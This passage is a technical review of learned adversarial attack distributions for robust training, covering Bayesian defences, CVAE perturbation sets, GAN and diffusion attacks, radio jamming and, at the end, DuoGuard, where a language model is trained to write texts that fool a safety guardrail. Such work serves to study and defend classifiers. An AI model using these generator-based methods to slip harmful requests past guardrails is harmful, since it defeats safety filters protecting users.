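| ResNet-18 | learned channel | 76 | 58 | 58 |

On ResNet-18 the learned channel beat the mixture by five points under PGD, the reverse of the result on MNIST. The adversarial-training baseline failed to learn even the clean task, as Arce and colleagues acknowledge, so its 5% score can't be used to judge adversarial training. They describe the set-up as unoptimised and present these results as a sign that the framework extends to larger problems, not as the paper's main contribution.

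The results for the undefended ResNet-18 cast doubt on the strength of the attack, and therefore on whether any of the networks are robust. Multi-step PGD should be much stronger than a single step against an undefended network, as it was in Wang and Yu's experiments, but here the extra steps made no difference. The step size may have been too small, or the gradients may have been uninformative. Similar one-step and multi-step results are less suspicious for the defended networks, since the two are often close when a network is truly robust. But those networks were tested with the same attack, which seems to have worked badly on the undefended network, the easiest target.

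The size of the budget also suggests that 79% is not the shallow network's true worst-case accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the longest perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. An L2 budget of 2 therefore includes every attack in the standard L∞ test, which reduces the accuracy of undefended networks to about zero. If 79% were the true worst-case accuracy, the network would beat the best one on RobustBench, which scores 73.71%. That is very unlikely for a shallow network with no extra training data.

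However, the images may be on a different scale. Many programs divide CIFAR-10 pixels by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25. A budget of 2 would then correspond to about 0.5 on the original scale. This would remove the conflict with RobustBench but would not explain why 32% of images survived on the undefended network regardless of the number of attack steps.

Arce and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, so the reported accuracies have not been checked against an attack that does not use gradients. This doesn't show that the defences fail, but the check matters on MNIST, where the gradient-free Square Attack was usually the strongest attack in Croce and Hein's tests. It also matters for Bayesian networks, because each draw of θ has a different gradient, and an attacker who follows the gradient of one draw may fail to fool the average prediction. The MNIST results are still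 more credible than those for CIFAR-10, since PGD reduced the undefended network's accuracy on MNIST from 32% after one step to 6% after 50.

### Earlier Bayesian defences

Arce and colleagues describe their framework as, to their knowledge, the first that is both statistically rigorous and fully Bayesian. The closest earlier attempt is that of Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*. They objected that existing defences minimise a single estimate of the worst-case loss and ignore adversaries who exceed the assumed limits. Their method alternates between random draws of an attacked dataset D′ and of the classifier's parameters:

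p(θ|D′) ∝ exp(−L(D′, θ)) · p(θ),
p(D′|θ, D) ∝ exp(L(D′, θ) − α · c(D′, D)),

where c is the cost of changing the data and α its weight. The classifier favours parameters with a low loss, and the attacker favours data with a high one. Drawing in turn from two conditional distributions is known as Gibbs sampling. It produces samples from a joint distribution, provided that one exists with both of these conditionals.

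Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both the classifier's and the attacker's formulas as its conditionals. For example, suppose θ has two possible values, equally plausible beforehand, and there are two attacked datasets, A and B. The first θ has a loss of 0 on A and 1 on B, and the second has a loss of 1 on A and 0 on B. Any joint distribution has one odds ratio, which measures how strongly the first θ goes together with A, and both conditionals must give the same value for it. The classifier's formula gives e² = 7.4, because it pairs each θ with the dataset it fits. The attacker's formula gives e⁻² = 0.14, because it pairs each θ with the dataset it fits badly. The costs cancel in the odds ratio, so no choice of α can make the two values equal.

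The alternating draws can still settle into a stable pattern and train a useful classifier, but that pattern is not a posterior distribution. Arce and colleagues say their criticism is formal and does not concern the method's practical value. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) found its method only slightly better than others on Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs, and considered its Bayesian treatment the same as that of an earlier Bayesian GAN.

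In the learned channel of Arce and colleagues, the attacked input and the label depend on each other. The model behind the proactive defence makes the attacked input depend on x and θ, and the label depend on the attacked input, but the learned attacker also receives the label. Suppose an image could show a cat or a dog. If the label is cat, the attacker produces an input to which the classifier gives a cat probability of 0.4. If the label is dog, it produces one with a dog probability of 0.2. The formula then assigns the two labels probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, which do not add up to 1. The surrogate still makes sense as an average loss, but it is no longer a bound on the log-probability of the labels. The same problem affects any training attack that uses the correct label, including the worst-case attack in the derivation of adversarial training. An attack based on the classifier's own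 prediction avoids it.

The posterior formula also needs one fixed rule for how the attacker would respond to each θ, but the learned attacker keeps changing during training. A network that took the classifier's parameters or gradients as input could provide such a rule. For future work, Arce and colleagues propose more sophisticated learned channels, such as "an amortized generative adversary". Their present attacker already uses one network for every image, so they presumably want something more general, perhaps a network that also adapts to different classifiers without retraining.

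Earlier work limits the claim to be first. *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) combined adversarial training with a Bayesian network to find a better way of using randomness than adding noise to every layer. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for adversarial training of Bayesian networks with certified guarantees, which the learned channel lacks. Arce and colleagues cite neither paper. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the min-max problem by using a Bayesian attacker, which selects the attack by statistical inference instead of maximising the loss.

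The framework draws mostly on adversarial risk analysis, in which a defender describes what the attacker might want and derives a distribution of attacks from that. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to classifiers because game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and resources, which is unrealistic in security. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2024) developed the approach further. Naveiro and Ríos Insua worked on both papers and on the 2025 framework.

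Suppose a spammer gains 1 unit if a message gets past the spam filter, but loses some amount for each word changed. The defender believes this amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.5. If the message needs three changes to pass, the attack is worthwhile when the loss per word is below 0.33, which has a probability of 67%. If the defender improves the filter so that five changes are needed, the probability drops to 40%. The adversarial channel therefore depends on θ, as in Arce's framework, but its probabilities come from the defender's beliefs about the spammer's gains and losses.

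Gallego and colleagues offer two ways to use such a channel. The first uses approximate Bayesian computation at test time. It simulates many clean inputs and attacks on them, then keeps the simulations whose result resembles the input received. Arce and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for high-dimensional inputs because almost no simulation comes close. The second, for classifiers that have gradients, moves the computation to training by simulating attacks and making the classifier robust to them. The thesis *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) states the scope of this line of work: two classes, attacks only at test time, and an attacker who changes only malicious examples, such as spam.

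The 2025 framework also covers only test-time attacks, but it allows more than two classes and attacks on non-malicious examples. Its learned channel drops the model of what the attacker wants and is trained only to increase the classifier's loss, with no penalty for changing the input. It would therefore disguise ordinary mail as spam as readily as the reverse, though a spammer has no reason to disguise ordinary mail. Whether the learned distribution covers a real adversary's attacks depends on how closely that adversary's aims match the training loss.

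## Attack distributions learned from recorded examples

A defender who has recorded examples of altered inputs can train the generator to reproduce those alterations instead of training it to increase the classifier's loss. The generator then learns how inputs change in practice, for instance how fog alters a photograph, and its distribution p(x'|x) is the same for every classifier. The loss-driven generators of the earlier sections learn from the current classifier's mistakes, so their distribution p(x'|x, θ) changes with the classifier's parameters θ. Training on recordings makes the perturbations more realistic, but the recordings include only changes that someone has already observed.

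Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, developed this approach for changes that no formula describes well, such as weather and lighting. A norm budget suits these changes poorly because a moving shadow can greatly alter thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows.

### From recorded pairs to a set of perturbations

The method needs pairs (x, x'), where x' is an altered version of x. It fits a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) to them, which consists of three networks:

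1. The encoder receives both x and x' and outputs a Gaussian over a latent vector z, a list of numbers that describes the change from one to the other.
2. The prior network receives only x and outputs a Gaussian over the same vector, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
3. The decoder g receives x and a vector z drawn from the encoder's Gaussian, and tries to reproduce x'.

Training adjusts all three networks to maximise

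E[ log p(x'|z, x) ] − KL( q(z|x, x') ‖ p(z|x) ),

where q is the encoder's Gaussian and p(z|x) the prior network's. The decoder's output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 in every pixel, so the first term equals −½‖x' − g(z, x)‖² plus a constant and rewards accurate reproduction. The Kullback–Leibler term pulls the encoder's Gaussian towards the prior network's. Without it, the encoder could place the recorded changes anywhere in the latent space, and nobody would know which vectors to draw for a new image.

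After training, the encoder is no longer needed to produce perturbations. For any image x, the set of allowed perturbed images is

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The budget ε now limits the length of the latent vector u, and the decoder maps the ball of allowed vectors to a set of images. The defender gets an adversarial channel by drawing u from a standard Gaussian truncated at length ε. The defender can also search for the worst perturbation by running PGD on u, with the gradient passing back through both the classifier and the decoder.

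Wong and Kolter choose the radius ε using recorded pairs held out of training. For each pair, they measure the distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's mean in units of the prior's standard deviation, σ(x), and they set ε to the largest distance. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in a one-dimensional latent space, and the encoder places a recorded change at 2, the distance is 4. A single unusual pair can therefore determine the radius. They accept this because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small.

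Collecting pairs can be difficult because each pair must show the same scene with and without the change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related method that learns from two unpaired collections of images and then uses the learned model for robust training, possibly on a different dataset.

### Two tests of a learned set

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of how well a learned set fits recorded changes. The "necessary subset" test asks whether S(x) contains a close match to each recorded x':

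min over ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε of d( g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x), x' ) < δ,

where d is the mean squared error and δ the tolerance. PGD searches for the match, so the measured error is an upper bound on the true minimum. A set containing every possible image would pass this test perfectly and be useless. The "sufficient likelihood" test therefore asks whether random sampling gives the recorded change enough probability:

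E over u of [ p( x' | μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x ) ] ≥ δ,

where δ is now a minimum likelihood.

In their results, they replace this likelihood with the average squared error between x' and random samples. A low average error implies a high likelihood, but the likelihood can also be high when the average error is high. Suppose half the recorded changes set some quantity to 0 and half set it to 10. A generator that reproduces this pattern has an average squared error of 50, while one that always outputs 5, which never occurs, has a lower error of 25. The likelihood is correctly higher for the accurate generator, at 0.5 compared with about 0.000004 for the other, leaving out a constant factor common to both.

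A well-trained CVAE provably meets both conditions. Let A be the average squared reconstruction error under the encoder's Gaussian. A ball that holds half of this Gaussian's probability must contain a vector with squared error at most 2A, because otherwise the average would exceed A. The KL term limits how far this ball can lie from the prior network's mean, which gives a radius at which S(x) contains the match. The corresponding bound for random samples has a factor that grows exponentially with the KL divergence and the radius, so it is probably too loose to be useful at the values in the experiments. Neither theorem limits how strange the other images in S(x) can be.

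The table gives the measured errors on test images.

| Recorded change | Error of best match | Average error of random samples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ noise of 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 585.5 |
| MNIST, rotation, scaling and shifting | 0.11 | 0.54 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, image corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 69.3 |
| Indoor scenes, lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 65.8 |

For L∞ noise, the best match in the learned set is only slightly closer than a random sample, so the set reproduces little of the specific noise in each recording. An ordinary L∞ budget contains every such perturbation exactly, so learned sets are more useful for structured changes such as rotation, scaling and shifting. For these, one recorded change per image gave about the same best-match error as an unlimited number.

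### Image corruptions

The CIFAR-10 recordings came from a program that applies 12 corruptions to each image at the highest severity: snow, frost, fog, four kinds of blur, and changes such as low contrast and JPEG compression. This gave 600,000 altered training images. The resulting radius was 28, but half of the recorded changes lay within a radius of 3.9.

Wong and Kolter trained wide residual networks on the recorded corruptions, on random samples from the CVAE, or on the worst perturbations that seven steps of latent PGD found within the full radius. They tested these classifiers against 50 steps of latent PGD at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the recorded changes. They also tested on three corruptions that neither the CVAE nor the classifiers had trained on. The results are accuracies in per cent.

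| Training | Clean | Recorded kinds | Unseen kinds | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Recorded corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| CVAE, random samples | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| CVAE, latent PGD | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

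Random samples from the CVAE were better training data than the recordings themselves, even for the unseen corruptions. The gain may come from extra variety, since the CVAE can produce blends and intermediate strengths of the recorded corruptions. However, the unseen corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and stronger or weaker colours) each belong to the same broad category as some of the recorded ones.

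Latent PGD barely improved accuracy on randomly chosen corruptions, but raised it by 12 points against a search at the largest radius. The L∞-trained network's lower scores are unsurprising, because it is a public model built for a different purpose and had no access to corrupted images. The robust accuracies in the last three columns also favour the CVAE-trained classifiers, because the same decoder produced both their training perturbations and the test attacks. Wong and Kolter do not report how these classifiers perform against ordinary norm-bounded attacks.

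### Changes of lighting

The lighting experiment used photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained under one fixed lighting angle labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly across different conditions, and 14.9% under a latent attack at the full radius of 17. Training on all the recorded conditions gave 45.2% and 27.1%. Latent PGD training gave 41.7% and 35.4%, so it was more robust than training on all the recorded conditions but less accurate without an attack.

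Training on random CVAE samples gave lower accuracy here than training on the real recordings, at 41.5% without an attack and 24.7% with one, so the samples' advantage on CIFAR-10 doesn't hold for every dataset. At the full radius, the attack began to cast dark shadows over objects, so some of the lost accuracy may come from images in which a person could not recognise the material either.

### What a certificate over a learned set promises

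Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing in the latent space to prove that a classifier withstands a range of perturbations. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the latent vector many times, decodes and classifies each result, and predicts the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least p under this noise, no latent shift shorter than s·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

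Certification used 10,000 votes per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. With these settings, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.9993, for which Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.2. Noise with s = 0.84 can therefore certify a radius of at most 0.84 × 3.2 ≈ 2.7, and larger radii need more noise.

On CIFAR-10, s = 1.22 certified 66.1% of images at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9. With s = 3.19, the share certified at 3.9 rose to 39.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.7% and accuracy on unseen corruptions to 65.0%. The paper also lists 86.7% as the share certified at 2.7 for s = 3.19, which equals the clean accuracy and is probably a misprint. No image was certifiable at 10.2. The paper suggests that the noise vectors, given as about 23 long, come too close to the edge of the learned set. But in a latent space of about 500 dimensions, noise with s = 3.19 is typically about 71 long,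 far outside the radius of 28, so the decoder was probably producing images unlike any recording. In the lighting task, the method certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, which contains half of the recorded changes.

Each certificate applies to one original image and one decoder. It means that, with high confidence, no latent vector within the stated radius changes the vote. It does not cover images that the decoder cannot produce, which usually include the recorded image. The best-match error of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is more than twice the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, so a classifier could still misclassify the recorded image after classifying its best match correctly.

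The certificate also assumes that the program has the original image x, but in use it receives only the altered image x'. This does not matter in ordinary smoothing, because (x + δ) + noise = x + (δ + noise). Noisy copies of an attacked image are therefore shifted noisy copies of the original, which the certificate for x covers. Decoders do not generally have this property. If x' = g(z, x), decoding fresh noise around x' gives g(noise, x'), whereas the certificate covers g(z + noise, x). The guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to a classifier that receives only altered images.

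### Recorded changes and an adversary who adapts

An adversary chooses an attack based on the classifier's parameters, whereas fog does not depend on them. A classifier that handles recorded corruptions well can therefore still be vulnerable to an adversary who selects among similar ones. The classifier trained on recorded corruptions correctly labelled 87.7% of new images with the same corruptions, but only 42.4% when a search chose the perturbation within the smallest test radius. The L∞-trained network, which had seen none of these corruptions, reached 60.2% against the same search.

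Latent PGD training addresses this weakness inside S(x) by combining a set learned from recordings with a search that follows the classifier's loss, but it offers no such protection outside S(x). Suppose a defender records a random sample of 1,000 attacks from one source, and a learned set fixed in advance contains a close match to each. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of future attacks from that source lack a close match. But if the adversary notices the defence and switches to a new kind of attack, every new attack may lack one, and the defender could not tell this from tests on the recorded data.

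Records of real attacks may also omit the most successful ones, because defenders mostly record the attacks they detect. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses an unknown perturbation distribution by learning a mixture of Gaussians within a norm budget and using it to estimate the risk cautiously. This method needs no recordings, but it again assumes that attacks stay within the budget.

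### Generated attacks outside the norm budget

An adversary can generate images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN to produce realistic images of a requested class from random noise. They then searched the noise space for images that the target classifier mislabelled. The search also required a second classifier, trained with the GAN, to recognise the requested class, which made it more likely that the image still showed the right digit or face. A penalty kept each search near its random starting point, so different searches gave different images.

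The generated images have no small perturbation budget to guarantee their correct labels, so five people labelled each image and the majority answer was used. An attack counted as successful if the majority chose the requested class and the classifier predicted a different one. The table compares the success rates with those of norm-bounded attacks. For the two certified defences, the middle column gives the highest success rate their certificates allow at an L∞ budget of 0.1.

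| Target classifier | Norm-bounded attack, success in % | Generated images, success in % |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified defence | at most 35.0 | 86.6 |
| MNIST, second certified defence | at most 5.8 | 88.8 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| SVHN, PGD training | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| CelebA (faces, labelled by gender), PGD training | 20.5 | 91.1 |

The two columns measure different things, because a norm-bounded attack has to alter a given test image, whereas the GAN attack can search for any image that fools the classifier. Against the certified defences, every generated image fooled the classifier, and the percentage is the share of these images that people gave the intended label. Song and colleagues point out that the certificates remain valid because they don't cover this kind of attack. The results show that a guarantee against small perturbations gives little assurance against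 an adversary who can supply a new image.

When people were shown a real and a generated MNIST image, they identified the generated one 77% to 78% of the time. They identified PGD images 88% to 93% of the time when the PGD budget was large enough to succeed about as often as the generated images. Most of the generated attacks were specific to the network they targeted. An undefended network of the same design correctly classified 95.1% of the images that fooled the PGD-trained MNIST network.

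Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, generated attacks without a search. They first trained a GAN on ordinary images, then trained a copy of its generator to produce images that the target classifier misclassifies but that stay close to what the original generator makes from the same noise. The trained copy produced 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least 2.5 minutes for the method of Song and colleagues.

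On four PGD-trained MNIST classifiers, AT-GAN succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time and PGD 5.9% to 81.1%. On three PGD-trained CelebA classifiers, AT-GAN succeeded at least 97.8% of the time and PGD less than 12%. These figures are less reliable than those of Song and colleagues because they appear to rest on the class requested from the generator, which human labellers appear not to have checked. If an image no longer shows that class, the classifier may be right to give it another label. Wang, He and colleagues mark some of their sample images as unrealistic.

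Newer attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *VENOM* (2025), for example, uses one to create unrestricted adversarial images from text descriptions.

### Diffusion and flow models in training, 2024 to 2026

A diffusion model can also learn from recorded attacks. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, attacked 60,000 MNIST training images with PGD at an L2 budget of 2, and 51,918 of the attacks succeeded. They trained a diffusion model on the successful ones with their original labels, then used it to generate 100 new images of each digit. The classifier gave 93.6% of these images a different label from the one requested, compared with 0.5% of images from a diffusion model trained on clean images.

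The new model also reproduced the pattern of classifier errors that PGD causes. For each digit, Beerens and colleagues compared how often the classifier predicted each class on generated images and on PGD images, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.98. The model had learned the recorded distribution well, which is also a reason to doubt that it covers attacks PGD misses. Beerens and colleagues propose the model as a source of training data, including for errors that are otherwise hard to find, but they did not train a classifier on its output. They report no human check of the labels, and because the images have no originals, no perturbation budget limits how far they can differ from the requested digit.

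Flow models transform one distribution into another along a continuous path. *FlowPure* (2025) trains one on pairs of attacked and clean images to turn attacked inputs back into clean ones before classification, which is the reverse of generating attacks. It varies the attack settings during training so that the model doesn't specialise in one configuration. This widens the range of recorded attacks but still leaves out other kinds of attack.

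Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, come closer to a full training loop. Their neural network learns a transport map that moves each sample of ordinary data to a more damaging place, and a classifier trains against the resulting worst-case distribution. In the July 2026 revision, they prove convergence under mild assumptions and report stable training of robust classifiers. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model that generates ordinary images learns to move them to where a chosen risk is high. In both cases the attack is learned from the risk, not from what real adversaries have done. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, develop the same idea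 mainly to generate worst-case samples for stress tests.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train on samples from an explicit attack distribution and need no generator. Its density is proportional to

exp( c₂ · L(θ, x', y) − c₁ · ‖x' − x‖² ),

the same form as Ye and Zhu's attack distribution. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the weight of distance and loss. Langevin dynamics, a series of gradient steps with added noise, draws the samples. The classifier then trains with weights proportional to exp(−c₂ · L), which reduce the influence of the most damaging samples. With c₂ = 1 and two samples whose losses are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

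These weights cancel the sampling's bias towards damaging images. With enough samples, the method therefore minimises the average loss under plain Gaussian noise around each image, but with few samples the attacks still have some influence. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness, which they define as the probability that a random perturbation, rather than a chosen one, fails to fool the classifier.

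Diffusion models also help robust training without producing attacks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them to supply extra images for adversarial training and trains the classifier to align its internal features with the diffusion model's. The combination improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

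## Learned attackers for radio receivers and text filters

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker altered an image within a budget that the designer chose. For a radio receiver, part of the budget is physical, because the adversary has limited power to transmit interference. For a text filter that screens for harmful requests, the adversary can reword a request in any way that keeps its meaning, and no norm describes that limit.

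### A transmitter and receiver trained against a jammer

The word "channel" has two meanings in radio. The physical channel is the path between two antennas. It weakens and distorts every signal and adds noise, even without an attack. The adversarial channel is still the distribution of attacked inputs, p(x'|x, θ). At the receiver, this distribution also depends on the physical channel, because the adversary's interference travels through the air.

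*A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (Dong, Wang and Yao, 2021) trains a transmitter and a receiver together as an autoencoder. The transmitter's encoder turns one of 16 messages into 14 numbers, which describe seven transmitted symbols. The signal's energy, which is the sum of the 14 numbers' squares, may not exceed 3.5. The physical channel adds Gaussian noise, and the receiver's decoder outputs a probability for each message. The block error rate is the share of messages that the decoder gets wrong.

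In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) attacked autoencoder communication systems with a universal perturbation, a single interfering signal that works for every message. When Dong, Wang and Yao repeated this attack, an undefended autoencoder made more errors than a conventional system with a standard error-correcting code, although it made fewer than the conventional system when there was no attack.

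Weak interference can cause errors because noise has already pushed some signals close to the decoder's decision boundary. Suppose the signals for two messages lie 2 apart, so that the decoder errs when a signal moves more than 1 towards the other. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 in that direction causes an error 0.6% of the time. Adding a perturbation of length 0.2 in the same direction raises the rate to 2.3%, although the perturbation could never cause an error alone.

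For the defence, a generator G receives the transmitted signal x and outputs a perturbation, which the program multiplies by ε = 0.2 and adds to the received signal y. With D for the decoder and s for the message, the two networks solve

min over θ of L(D(y), s) + L(D(y + εG(x)), s),
max over φ of L(D(y + εG(x)), s).

This is the objective of Wang and Yu with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. Dong, Wang and Yao stabilise training by penalising large gradients in both networks, whereas Wang and Yu applied a penalty only to the classifier's objective. The generator's last layer fixes the length of its output. If that length is 1, the perturbation has an energy of 0.04, about 1% of the signal's limit. If it equals the length of the longest permitted signal, the perturbation's energy is 4% of the limit.

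The generator takes no random noise as input, so once trained it can produce only 16 perturbations, one for each message, although Dong, Wang and Yao expected it to produce varied ones. It also has access to the transmitted signal, which a real jammer seldom gets in time to use.

Dong, Wang and Yao published their results as error curves. Under white-box attacks, their system did about as well as an autoencoder trained on attacked signals, and it did better without an attack. Under black-box attacks, which used perturbations computed on a different network, its error rate stayed close to its rate without an attack, while the comparison system's was high.

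But the comparison system apparently trained on perturbations computed in advance, which is a weaker defence than training on fresh attacks. All the test attacks came from a one-step gradient method, and image classifiers have often resisted such attacks while failing against PGD. Dong, Wang and Yao did not report a test with an iterative attack or with a new generator trained against the finished decoder. Such a test could now use a stronger attack network. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) reports one that causes higher block error rates than earlier attacks of equal power.

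### Interference that resembles noise

A modulation classifier identifies how a radio signal encodes its data, for instance whether its phase takes four values or eight. Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, trained a generator to attack such a classifier through a realistic physical channel. The classifier receives

x' = x + Hδ,

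where δ is the transmitted perturbation and H is the physical channel's effect on it. H combines rapid random fading, shadowing by obstacles and loss of power with distance. The attacker knows the classifier, its training data and the probability distribution of H, but not the value of H at the moment of the attack. (CDI stands for channel distribution information.)

Not knowing H makes the attack much harder. If the physical channel is equally likely to shift the perturbation's phase by any angle, the average perturbation at the receiver is zero. A perturbation designed for one angle may arrive pointing away from the nearest error. The attacker therefore needs perturbations that remain harmful after many distortions.

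The generator turns random noise z into δ without seeing the signal it will interfere with. If the squared L2 length of δ exceeds the power limit, the program scales it down to the limit. Training maximises

E[ Σ L(f(x + Hδ), f(x)) + R₁(Hδ) + 50 · R₂(Hδ) ],

where the average is over z and H, the sum is over the training signals, and L measures how far the classifier's prediction moves from the one it made without the attack. R₁ and R₂ come from two discriminators, networks that try to recognise the generator's output as it arrives at the receiver. The first compares it with Gaussian noise, so R₁ rewards interference that a receiver would mistake for ordinary noise. The second compares it with gradient-based perturbations that no physical channel has distorted, so R₂ rewards interference that still resembles an effective attack on arrival.

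The two rewards conflict, because if the received perturbation were independent Gaussian noise, the attack would be no more harmful than a slightly noisier connection. The weight of 50 favours the second discriminator. Both discriminators also give the generator examples to match, which may reduce mode collapse.

Sinha and Soysal used RML2016.10a, a public dataset of radio signals, and kept only signals with ten times the power of the noise. They attacked VTCNN2, a convolutional network with no defense. Their generator reduced the network's accuracy as much as earlier attacks adapted to the same physical channel, with about half the power (3 dB less).

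To defend the classifier, Sinha and Soysal added the generator's perturbations to the training data and retrained it. According to their accuracy curves, this markedly improved robustness to the generator's attack and also helped against the other attacks they tried. Training on ordinary gradient-based perturbations, or on those of an earlier generator designed without a physical channel, gave little protection against the new attack. Adding Gaussian noise to the training signals also worked, but they consider it impractical because the best noise level depends on the current physical channel between attacker and receiver.

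The attack and defence generators had different architectures, so the test did not simply repeat the training attack. However, Sinha and Soysal do not report whether they retrained the attacking generator after the classifier had changed. That test matters because a new generator had greatly weakened Wang and Yu's image classifier.

A defender can measure how signals fade in a given place, which gives a better basis for judging coverage than the arbitrary perturbation limit used for images. But the defender doesn't know where the adversary will be. In open space, halving the distance to the receiver quadruples the received power. This 6 dB gain is larger than the learned attack's advantage over the other attacks.

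### What changes when the input is text

A guardrail is a classifier that flags harmful content in users' messages to a large language model or in the model's answers. Its inputs are sequences of tokens (words or word fragments), so an attacker cannot change them by arbitrarily small amounts.

As a result, no norm budget works well. "How do I kill a process?" is a harmless question about computers, but replacing "process" with "person" makes it harmful. Translating the question into French changes almost every word but keeps the label the same. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow the edit that changes the label and forbid the one that preserves it. A generator can then raise the classifier's loss simply by writing a text whose true label has changed.

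Training the generator is also harder for text. The reparameterisation trick needs samples that can change by small amounts. A sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different token, so no gradient can pass directly from the classifier's loss through the text to the generator.

One way to avoid this problem is to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that adversarial training on perturbed embeddings was effective even though such embeddings need not correspond to any real text. The other way is to let the generator write whole texts and learn from which of them fool the classifier.

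### The two-player game behind DuoGuard

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* to train a guardrail called DuoGuard. They mainly wanted more training data in languages other than English. They started from about 2.06 million labelled texts, 81% in English and the rest in French, Spanish or German. The generator is a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the main classifier has 0.5 billion. For each starting text x with label y, the generator writes eight new texts on the same subject in a chosen language, and these texts should have the same label.

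The theoretical objective is

min over θ of max over φ of E[ −log p_θ(y|x') ] − β · KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref),

where p_φ is the generator's distribution over texts and p_ref that of the original language model. The generator earns the classifier's cross-entropy loss but pays for moving away from p_ref, which keeps its output close to ordinary language. Its best reply to a fixed classifier is

p(x'|x, y) ∝ p_ref(x'|x, y) · exp(loss/β).

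Adversarial distributional training has a solution of the same form, with λ in place of β. If p_ref gave every text the same probability, the KL penalty would be an entropy term.

β determines how sharply the generator concentrates on errors. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 50% for one text and 1% for another. At β = 1, the formula multiplies their original probabilities by 2 and 100, so the harder text gains a factor of 50. At β = 0.01, the value Deng and colleagues used in training, it gains a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰. The ideal generator would then write almost nothing but the texts with the highest loss.

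In practice, they train the generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts where one fooled the classifier and the other did not. DPO raises the probability of the first relative to the second, measured against p_ref, and needs no gradient from the classifier. They then retrain the classifier from scratch on the original data plus the generated texts it misclassified.

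### What the convergence proof assumes

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, as similar games did in earlier sections, and that alternating best replies converge to it at a steady rate. The second claim is the stronger one, since best replies can also cycle forever. It assumes a finite set of possible texts and exact best replies by both players, and it needs β to be large enough that

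4 / (δ · α · β · γ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1.

Here γ is the lowest probability the classifier may give to either label, α is the lowest overall probability the generator gives to any possible text, and δ is a lower bound on the constant that normalises the generator's distribution.

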